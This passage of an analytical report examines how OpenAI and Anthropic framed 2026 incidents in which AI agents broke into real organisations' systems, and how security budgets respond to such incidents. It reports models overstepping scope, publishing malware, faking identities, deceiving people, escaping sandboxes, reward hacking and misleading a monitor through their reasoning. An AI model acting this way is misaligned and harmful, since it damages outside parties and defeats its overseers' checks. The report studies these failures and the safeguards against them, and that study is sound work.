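| Several groups | Rules on when to escalate a warning, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run | None |
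| Several groups | Revision of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities | None |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. OpenAI listed the intervention thresholds under alignment, but a threshold that halts a training run is more like an alarm than a change to the model.

Delays were the most visible setback. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environment and extend monitoring, so that delay belongs mainly to the first two groups. It was also holding back the largest run, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. This was the only stated delay with a clear alignment purpose. Outside experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) said the investigation may have used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but the investigation served every group.

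Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, requested $100 million of computing to build cyber defences and the release of details about the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The computing would have gone to conventional security, though in OpenAI's notice Delangue had described the incident as a lesson about AI safety, and elsewhere as an attack by an autonomous agent.

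### Whether the mix followed the description

Roughly speaking, OpenAI bought security controls first and added alignment work when it began to describe the incident as misalignment. The heading of the July notice could explain that order, but a simpler explanation is that any company with intruders in its network closes the network first, whatever it calls them. The security heading also did not exclude alignment, which was among the planned actions on the first day.

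The measures match the findings more closely than they match the headings. Monitors had not covered the tests, so OpenAI made monitoring compulsory. Agents had followed instructions from strangers on a message board, so OpenAI began training models to distrust such instructions. Agents had also kept working on impossible tasks, so it began rewarding them for stopping.

The choice of investigators could still have shaped the framing earlier. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what had happened on the networks, and METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. Investigators tend to find the kinds of causes they look for, and METR could not have reported a failed safeguard as the main cause because safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation. Bringing in both kinds of investigator made it likely that OpenAI's final account would cover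 both security and the agents' behaviour. A company that hired only a security firm might have ended up with an equally accurate report but no alignment measures. None of the framing experiments has tested whether the choice of investigators affects spending in this way.

It is also unclear how many of the measures resulted from the incident. OpenAI wrote that many of its alignment methods were in development well before July. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its internal policy. Forlini reported that the policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had an interest in appearing to plan ahead, but the policy did exist, and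 a rule about a model's abilities applies however people describe the latest incident.

The table also doesn't show how OpenAI divided its spending. It has seven rows for alignment and eight for security controls, but one measure might cost a hundred times as much as another. The only continuing cost with a figure is monitoring, at 20%, or $20 million for every $100 million of computing that OpenAI monitors. Both frames support monitoring, so even that figure doesn't show which had more influence. It would be more informative to know how many staff moved to each team and how many were still there after training resumed.

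## Anthropic's change of explanation between July and September 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It found that its Claude models had broken into several real organisations' systems. On 30 July it described these incidents mainly as an operational failure, but by 9 September it was calling the models' behaviour misaligned. The company and most of the incidents were the same both times, so if the description of an incident affects which safeguards get funded, Anthropic's remedies should have changed when its description did.

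### The July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The runs that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, similar to OpenAI's ExploitGym tasks but set in a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environment. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In six runs, models got into the systems of three real organisations.

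The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software on a public registry would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. Fifteen outside systems ran the software. An internal research model attacked a real company but stopped when it realised that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

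Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test), but conceded that the distinction was not sharp. It argued mainly that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It also contrasted the open connection with the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited, and noted that its newest model had stopped on its own.

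Most of the remedies followed from that judgement. Anthropic promised to secure its whole testing process, check its vendors more rigorously, monitor test transcripts continuously and improve its tools for investigating them. But it also wrote that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and that it would "focus more training" in this area. It mentioned continued investment in alignment and said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

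The claim about what the models believed spread quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published the same day, repeated that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that it had been too confident in the claim.

### The August account

The description had already changed before the September assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning: the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing the internet was simulated. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic was still investigating both.

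Anthropic spent August mostly on containment and monitoring. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it added a similar classifier to them.

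Outside testers could resume only after agreeing to new rules, which required them to confirm that the sandbox was sealed, check that each task was solvable and monitor runs as they happened. They also had to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the claim is false and can mislead the model about where it is, but the instruction still applies. This rule costs almost nothing. It is hard to classify because testers adopt it as a security practice, but it works by changing what the model tries to do.

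Anthropic had done much of the alignment work in the August post before the July announcement. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks. The post also reported an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as serious.

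The largest transfer of staff also predated the July incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding 150 product engineers" to security as part of its response. But according to Anthropic's post, the transfer was part of a security effort that began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anyone who measured the effect of the July incidents from news reports would have wrongly counted those 150 engineers.

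### What the September assessment tested

On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff had noticed a set that the July search had missed. In one transcript, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept it running, and it eventually broke into an outside system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

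The assessment's main experiments used resampling, in which researchers edit the evidence at a chosen point in an incident's transcript and run the model again from there many times. This can test the July explanation directly. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

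Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies were asked directly whether the results were real, while the original model often did not discuss it. But the original model had described 72% of the results as part of a simulation, so its silence explains only part of the gap.

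Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. In reruns, it took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. That rate was 67% when a record showed that the business had existed for years, but it fell to 23% with a notice forbidding access and to zero with an explicit note from the operator. Reminders of the permitted scope soon lost much of their effect on Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when they did so three turns earlier.

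In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself. But when researchers reran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

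Another Claude model simulated the outside world in the longer reruns, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusted comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### The 82% figure

In a different experiment in the assessment, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor created the surrounding world and tried to draw out misbehaviour. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

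The 82% rate does not show how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in cybersecurity tests generally. The July review found six runs with such attacks among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although the 141,006 runs covered several models and many solvable tasks. In AISI's test on the real internet, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 21% of runs. In every harmful run of the simulated exercise, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake.

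The comparison between models is more useful, because they all faced the same kind of exercise. It supports Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly. It gives less support to Anthropic's July suggestion that more advanced models respond better, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did severe harm in only 21% and 22% of runs. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to leave a sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70% on this test, although Anthropic called Mythos 5 the worst of its production models across all these tests.

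### How far the judgement changed

In September, Anthropic kept its operational explanation, still calling the configuration error the proximate cause and believing that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But it was no longer confident about the models' beliefs, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" based only on what the models said. In July it had largely excused the models' conduct as a reasonable mistake, but it now treated that conduct as a second failure, which the open connection had exposed.

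AISI's test supports the revision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the internet access in that test was deliberate, so a false statement about it cannot be the whole explanation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. The answer affects which safeguards are worth funding. If training made the difference, more of it should help, but if the models recognised the test, their better scores are weak evidence that the training worked.

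Anthropic also admitted in the assessment that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on early alignment environments, such as impossible tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure, and one without them. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic chose that version because its alignment scores, though slightly worse, were within the usual variation.

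Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it more alignment environments. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

This is the clearest example at either laboratory of alignment work losing out, and it lost out to a more convenient product rather than to better access controls. Inside a company that sells models, alignment and security may both compete mainly with work that makes the product quicker to build or more pleasant to use, although debates about framing usually assume that they compete with each other for money.

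### METR's role

METR was due to check Anthropic's explanation independently. Their agreement, which Anthropic described in September, ran for an initial eight weeks, much longer than the six days METR's team had spent at OpenAI's offices. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers were getting the same kind of access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff.

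METR separately reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself and was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's home page later featured its OpenAI investigation and a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but no findings about the four incidents. The September explanation therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiments.

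### October and November

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It chose to restrict access, though a month earlier it had explained its models' misbehaviour in terms of alignment.

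On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, what appears to be the most expensive measure of the period came from a general view of the risks rather than from the description of any one event.

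### Whether the remedies followed the description

The table sets each description beside the main measures Anthropic announced or reported with it.

| Date | Description | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | **Security:** safer test environments, stricter checks on vendors. **Monitoring:** continuous review of test transcripts. **Alignment:** more training on the conduct seen in Mythos 5 |
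| 31 August | An operational failure and two alignment issues | **Security:** stronger sandboxes, paused tests, rules for outside testers. **Monitoring:** real-time blocking, wider review of internal use. **Alignment:** research on reward hacking, closer review of training environments |
| 9 September | Misaligned behaviour, exposed by a configuration error | **Monitoring:** an extra classifier for similar incidents. **Alignment:** new tests before release, more training that rewards stopping |
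| 9 October | Unintended actions by models | **Security:** no live internet access in internal evaluations |
| 30 November | General risks, with no incident cited | **Security and alignment:** a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model |

Alignment measures appeared before the description changed, so the remedies did not simply follow the frame. Anthropic promised more training on the first day, and some of the work listed in August had begun in February. Containment also came first in practice, even though the August post already named two alignment issues.

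The evidence fits a weaker version of the prediction better. In July, Anthropic described its alignment remedy in a single sentence about training. By September, the remedy included specific tests, such as exercises with no permitted solution, and a commitment not to trade alignment for usability in the same way again. But Anthropic had also learned much more by then, and it could hardly have designed a test for biased reasoning before it knew that this was part of the problem.

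### Why the comparison cannot isolate the wording

Several other things happened in the same six weeks. AISI published its incident report on 4 August, which gave Anthropic a second case involving Mythos 5. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Around the time of the September assessment, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was resigning over fears that the company and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

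Anthropic was also under pressure from a member of the US House of Representatives. Greg Casar (2026) had sent the company questions on 10 August and called its reply of 24 August "insufficient". In a second letter on 2 September, he said that OpenAI had held back its largest training run, asked whether Anthropic would do something comparable, and requested a report as detailed as OpenAI's. The long assessment appeared a week later. The second letter cannot have prompted the experiments, because Anthropic had already mentioned them in its August reply, but it may have affected how soon and how fully the company published the results.

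Casar asked how often models had acted outside their authorised containers, who was reviewing the network logs, and what to make of a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion". To answer him, a company would have had to discuss both access and behaviour, regardless of what it had written in July.

A company might also choose its description of an incident to suit remedies it has already planned, which would reverse cause and effect. Anthropic had been repairing its training environments since the spring, and naming flawed training as a cause helped justify that work more publicly. The company also cited the difficulty of alignment as a reason for developers to slow down together, a policy it already supported. The July description had been convenient too, because it placed the main fault in a vendor's test environment and compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI.

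However, Anthropic admitted that it had dropped alignment training from Mythos 5 partly because employees preferred the result. A company looking only for a flattering explanation would have had little reason to reveal this. Together with the resampling results, the admission makes new evidence the most likely reason for the change in description. If the evidence changed both the description and the remedies, the two would change together even if wording had no effect on spending.

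Anthropic's internal records could help separate these explanations by showing when someone first proposed each measure, when managers approved it, and what they knew at the time. If managers had rejected an alignment measure in early August and approved it in September without new evidence about the models, that would suggest the description mattered. Anthropic could also run a framing experiment on its own employees, although one company might not have enough participants.

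Anthropic ran one test that kept the actions the same and changed the account of them, but it ran the test on a monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed.

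Removing the reasoning also removes information, so the test does not measure the effect of wording alone. An AI monitor may also be easier or harder to persuade than a manager. The test is still useful to anyone buying behaviour monitoring. A model's explanation can mislead a monitor, so buyers should test how well the monitor works when given only the model's actions.

### The two laboratories compared

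OpenAI took 36 days to go from a security notice to a detailed discussion of misalignment, and Anthropic took 32 days to add alignment issues to its operational explanation. Both companies had mentioned some alignment work in their first announcements, and both strengthened containment and monitoring before they finished studying the models' behaviour.

They did so even though the models got out in different ways and each of Anthropic's runs involved a single model rather than a large group. The shared sequence probably reflects how long different kinds of evidence take to collect. Network records can show within days how a model reached the internet, but finding out why it continued may require rerunning the same moment many times under different conditions.

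OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic's August post, published five days after OpenAI's technical report, used a simulation based partly on that report. The two companies therefore do not provide independent tests of whether framing affects spending. A third laboratory that published next could have copied both accounts.

The resource figures the two companies disclosed are not comparable either. OpenAI gave a figure for monitoring, while Anthropic's clearest figure was the 150 engineers it had moved before it knew about any of these incidents.

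## How organisations decide what to spend on security

OpenAI and Anthropic can respond to an incident by training their models differently. Most companies that use AI agents rent the model, so any money they spend after reading about an incident comes mainly from their security budget. A chief information security officer (CISO) usually proposes that budget, and senior managers or a board approve it. How an incident is described could change their beliefs about the risk, and economists have a simple model of how much such beliefs should affect spending.

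### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer database. They used four quantities:

- *z* is the extra money the company spends on security.
- *v* is the chance that an attempted breach succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- *L* is the cost of a breach, multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one.
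- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that an attempt still succeeds after the company has spent *z*.

The company should choose *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible. This is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before, so a company should stop when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

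Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company can make attacks less likely to succeed, but not less frequent. They had thieves and competitors in mind, but the assumption also fits a company that rents an AI agent fairly well. In the terms used for PocketOS, the company can pay to reduce *q*, the chance that a destructive action does serious harm, but *p*, the chance that the agent attempts such an action, depends mostly on the laboratory that trained it.

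For a worked example, take one of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb analysed, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1). Here α measures how effective each dollar of security is. With this formula, the best amount to spend is

*z*\* = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α.

Suppose that a breach would cost $4 million and there is a 50% chance of an attempt, so *L* is $2 million. Let *v* be 0.4 and α be 0.00001 per dollar, which means that the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then α*vL* is 8, and the best amount to spend is about $183,000. That reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds from 40% to 14%, and the expected loss from $800,000 to about $283,000. Spending another $183,000 would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent only about $111,000 in losses.

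### The 37% ceiling

In this example the company spends 23% of the loss it would otherwise expect. Gordon and Loeb proved that for this family of formulas, and for one other, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the formula used here, the maximum is 25%.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the 37% ceiling holds whenever the breach probability is log-convex in spending. This means that each successive dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the one before, or a smaller percentage. The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending. The last dollar removes one dollar of it, a fraction 1/*R*. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original expected loss *vL* must be at least *R* × *e*^(*z*\*/*R*). Rearranging gives

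*z*\*/(*vL*) ≤ (*z*\*/*R*) × *e*^(−*z*\*/*R*),

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/*e*, whatever the value of *z*\*/*R*.

The ceiling can fail when a company can almost eliminate a threat. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition about smoothness, the figure rose to nearly 100%. In his examples, later dollars remove a growing share of the remaining risk because they bring it close to zero.

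Some of the controls in this debate resemble Willemson's examples. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions made instant, irreversible deletion through its interface impossible, rather than just less likely. The 37% rule is therefore a poor reason to reject a control that removes a specific vulnerability, although it is a reasonable warning against buying ever more general protection.

The ceiling also applies only if there is no large entry cost. Gordon and Loeb noted that a company may sensibly spend nothing if it has to pay a big fixed sum before it gets any benefit. The company in the worked example gains about $334,000 from its spending, so it should reject any product with a fixed cost above that. The limit would be lower for a small firm with less to lose.

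### How a description could change the best amount

An account of someone else's incident should affect spending only if it changes what the company believes about *v*, *L* or α. The table shows how several such changes would affect the company in the example.

| What the company now believes | *v* | α per dollar | Best amount to spend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original beliefs | 0.4 | 0.00001 | $183,000 |
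| Attempts are more likely to succeed | 0.6 | 0.00001 | $246,000 |
| Controls are half as effective | 0.4 | 0.000005 | $200,000 |
| Controls are a fifth as effective | 0.4 | 0.000002 | $132,000 |
| Controls are twice as effective | 0.4 | 0.00002 | $150,000 |
| Attempts are more likely to succeed, and controls are a fifth as effective | 0.6 | 0.000002 | $275,000 |
| Attempts are more likely to succeed, and controls are twice as effective | 0.6 | 0.00002 | $195,000 |

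Weaker controls can raise or lower the amount a company should spend. If controls are half as effective, the company needs to buy more of them. If they are a fifth as effective, many are no longer worth the money, and below an eighth, the company should spend nothing. A reader who concludes that "agents get round controls" could therefore rationally want a larger or smaller security budget, depending on how much less effective the agents seem to make the controls.

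In the last two rows, the agent frame leads a manager to believe that agents are dangerous and hard to contain, while the boundary frame leads the same manager to believe that the company is exposed but that cheap fixes work well. In this example, the agent frame results in about $80,000 more spending on conventional security controls. The numbers are invented and other values would give other results, but they show that the boundary frame need not lead to larger security budgets and may lead to smaller, better-chosen ones.

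A frame could also change *L*. If a manager decides that an agent is 50% more likely to attempt something destructive, *L* rises from $2 million to $3 million. This has the same effect as raising *v* to 0.6, because the formula depends only on the product of *v* and *L*. So a company that cannot buy a better-behaved agent may respond to news of bad behaviour by buying stronger controls.

In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), the most exposed systems are extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001, a company should spend nothing when *v* is below about 0.1, because the system is already safe, or when *v* is above about 0.7, because protection costs too much. Under this formula, an account that made agents seem almost unstoppable could persuade a company to give up on protecting some systems.

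Gordon and Loeb's calculations assume a single decision by a company that cares only about average outcomes, and they exclude catastrophic losses. For PocketOS, permanently losing its customers' bookings might have been catastrophic, and a company that fears ruin should spend more than the formula gives. The model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for another way out after the company had blocked the routes it knew about. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who responds rationally to the defences. With this attacker included, the Gordon-Loeb model's spending figure was too low in a broad range of cases, and the defender's best investment could be as high as the full potential loss.

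Expected changes in technology can instead justify spending less. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extended the model over several periods and found that a possible shift in technology could lower the best level of investment. A CISO who expects the next generation of agents to behave better, or of controls to cost less, has a similar reason to delay spending.

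A company also counts only its own losses. Lelarge found that when a breach at one company can spread to others, strategic companies always invest less than would be best for the whole network. In the Hugging Face intrusion, much of the damage from OpenAI's weak enclosure fell on another company.

The most serious practical difficulty is that organisations cannot look up *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds, or α, which reflects how much spending reduces that chance. Gordon and Loeb admitted that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. Organisations therefore have to guess, and a vivid account of an incident can change a guess more easily than it can change a measurement. A framing experiment could ask security managers to set a budget and also to estimate how likely an agent in their company is to attempt what the account describes, how likely it is to succeed, and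 how much $100,000 of controls would reduce that chance. The answers would show which belief the wording had changed, and whether the budget followed from that belief.

### How executives say they decide

Few security executives seem to set priorities by calculating a numerical return on investment. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, mostly chief information security officers, at large organisations in health care, finance, retail, government and other sectors. Only a few mentioned using such a calculation. One called the idea "a fallacy", saying security is a cost of doing business. Another avoided telling his board there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach within five years, because he did not think the argument worked on executives.

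Some CISOs did find the arithmetic useful in places. One in retail could put a value on stolen payment-card records, since their exposure might trigger a $2 million fine, but not on the benefits of encryption. Another in finance had calculated that finding flaws early in the company's own software saved $1 million to $2 million. Both could put a price on a specific failure, which is hard to do for an AI agent that might delete a database.

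When Moore and colleagues asked executives to rank their methods for setting priorities, industry best practices and formal frameworks came top, followed by past attacks on the company and then numerical measures. Most of the executives who chose numerical measures ranked them only third among their own methods. Frameworks are structured lists of risks and controls, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CISOs used them to find gaps, rank those gaps and explain the ranking to people without technical knowledge.

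Frameworks could keep the latest headline from changing a security budget. One CISO complained about senior managers who read about a product and wanted him to evaluate it. He thought the company should probably fire him if a newspaper article could change its strategy. An incident described as a permissions failure fits under a framework's existing heading for access control, but one described as an agent's tendency to work around obstacles has no obvious place.

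But frameworks do not always determine the decision. One CISO's team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which it believed mattered most. Moore and colleagues wondered whether companies use frameworks to form their beliefs about risk or to support beliefs they already hold. If companies often use them to support existing beliefs, a striking incident could change the belief first and the framework entry afterwards.

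Incidents can also influence security spending through boards. In interviews for *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, experts said that directors without technical knowledge often ask "Could that happen to us?" after an incident appears in the media. Some of these boards relied heavily on the CISO to explain the risks, the programme's goals and even how to oversee it. Media coverage may therefore prompt a board to discuss AI agents, and the CISO may then interpret the incident for them. CISOs routinely buy access controls, logging and backups, so many of them will probably describe a rogue agent as an access problem before any money is spent.

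### Spending after a breach

The executives in the 2015 interviews had recently seen large budget increases. Budgets had generally grown outside government, and 88% of participants reported an increase. When Moore and colleagues asked why senior managers were so supportive, most participants mentioned breaches in the news, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. One CISO, whose budget had nearly doubled, said nobody had refused him money and that this was "because of the hype".

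This is direct, if dated, evidence that publicity about other companies' incidents can raise security spending. But IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and found most of the participants. The executives explained their employers' motives from memory, and the study had no comparison group of similar companies whose managers had missed the news. Moore and colleagues called their findings exploratory.

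Past attacks on an executive's own company seem to count for more than attacks on other companies, which received less support in the ranking of methods. A large retailer that had suffered a well-known breach was ready to invest heavily and hired a new CISO to plan where and how fast to spend the money. Five executives felt that senior managers did not support them enough. Their companies had not recently had problems that they attributed to weak security, and saw no reason to do more than the regulations required.

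The Gordon-Loeb model can partly explain this difference. A breach at another company is weak evidence about one's own *v*, since the other company may have had worse controls, whereas a breach at one's own company shows that the chance of a breach was not zero. But a breach can also make a risk easier to imagine without making it more likely, and the interviews cannot separate these two effects. They also cannot show whether a company that has just had a breach buys the right things. The retailer's managers asked for "planning and science" about where to spend, which suggests they were aware they might buy the wrong things.

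About 40% of participants had met some resistance to their requests. The reason was often doubt that the security team could hire enough people and carry out so many projects at once, rather than a shortage of money. Publicity can increase a budget quickly, but the team still needs trained security engineers to do the work.

Some companies act before anything goes wrong. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, Britain and the United States for *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* and found that larger and high-tech firms tended to have more proactive strategies. If that pattern holds, news about AI agents may matter most to the smaller and less technical companies that usually wait for a reason to spend, although they also have the smallest budgets.

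### Security budgets in 2025 and 2026

Overall security budgets grew slowly in 2024 and 2025, even as AI became the top purchasing priority. Hildreth (2025), in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*, reported average growth of 4%, down from 8% in 2024 and the lowest in five years. The 587 CISOs surveyed also reported that security's share of IT spending had fallen from 11.9% to 10.9%, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates*.

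The next edition of the survey covered 500 American security executives. Jones (2026) reported in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that overall spending rose 5%. But Muncaster (2026) noted in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* that median growth was flat and that 55% of respondents had kept their budgets level or cut them. Both can be true if a minority of companies raised their budgets a lot.

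IANS Research found that the organisational factors that mattered most for security budget growth were a company's ownership and its financial performance. Among venture-backed companies, 71% increased their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones. The Gordon-Loeb model includes neither factor and assumes that a company can always find the money for worthwhile protection. If ownership and financial performance dominate in practice, the way an incident is described can more easily affect what a company buys than how much it spends.

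The size of a typical increase supports this. Jones reported that companies with up to $100 million in revenue have security budgets of about $1 million. A 5% rise therefore gives the CISO another $50,000. In the worked example, raising *v* from 0.4 to 0.6 justified another $63,000. A CISO at a company of that size who became this much more worried would have to use a normal year's entire increase and still take $13,000 from something else, almost always another security control.

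Surveys from organisations with other interests in security mostly report faster growth. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on security spending, found that more than 80% of about 300 security leaders were continuing to increase budgets into 2027. Exabeam (2026), which sells security software, surveyed 750 decision-makers in 12 countries and described budget growth as unprecedented. In *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in security start-ups. Of those CISOs, 87% expected spending to rise.

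The sponsors' interests may explain part of the gap, but the survey questions also differ. A survey that counts how many companies expect an increase can produce a very high figure even if each increase is small. Larger companies may also be doing better than the average IANS client. The advisory firm ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found average growth of 5%, the same as IANS, although 58% of its respondents called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* described a similar pattern in a benchmark by RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retail and hospitality companies. Security spending had risen from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, and companies planned small changes for 2026. IANS and its partner Artico Search, a recruitment firm, also have an interest, since both benefit when security teams need help,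 but they are unlikely to have invented flat budgets.

### What "AI" means in a security budget

In the IANS survey, 69% of executives named AI as an area for new spending. That figure does not show how many were responding to incidents like PocketOS. A security team may be buying AI to do its own work faster, buying protection against criminals who use AI, or securing the AI agents that its colleagues have installed. Only the last has much to do with an agent that deletes a database. In the same survey, 51% named automating security operations and 39% named improving identity and access management, and both categories now include a lot of AI.

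Zhang and Colby's survey has the same difficulty. The CISOs they surveyed attributed higher spending mainly to attackers who use AI and to the extra systems that their own AI creates, but the article opens with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which might lead readers to think that the incident caused the spending. Automating security operations received the most first-place votes for 2027, ahead of securing a company's own AI. All seven of the most popular priorities for 2027 involved AI, whereas vulnerability management and the central collection of security logs led the list for 2026. The CISOs recalled the 2026 priorities from memory.

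Generative AI was also a top security priority before the summer's incidents. ETR (2026), a technology research firm, reported in March that protecting it had overtaken cloud security as the top budget priority among 517 security leaders. Neither the PocketOS deletion a month later nor the Hugging Face intrusion four months later can explain that ranking. Earlier incidents such as Replit's could have contributed, but so could the fact that companies were installing many agents.

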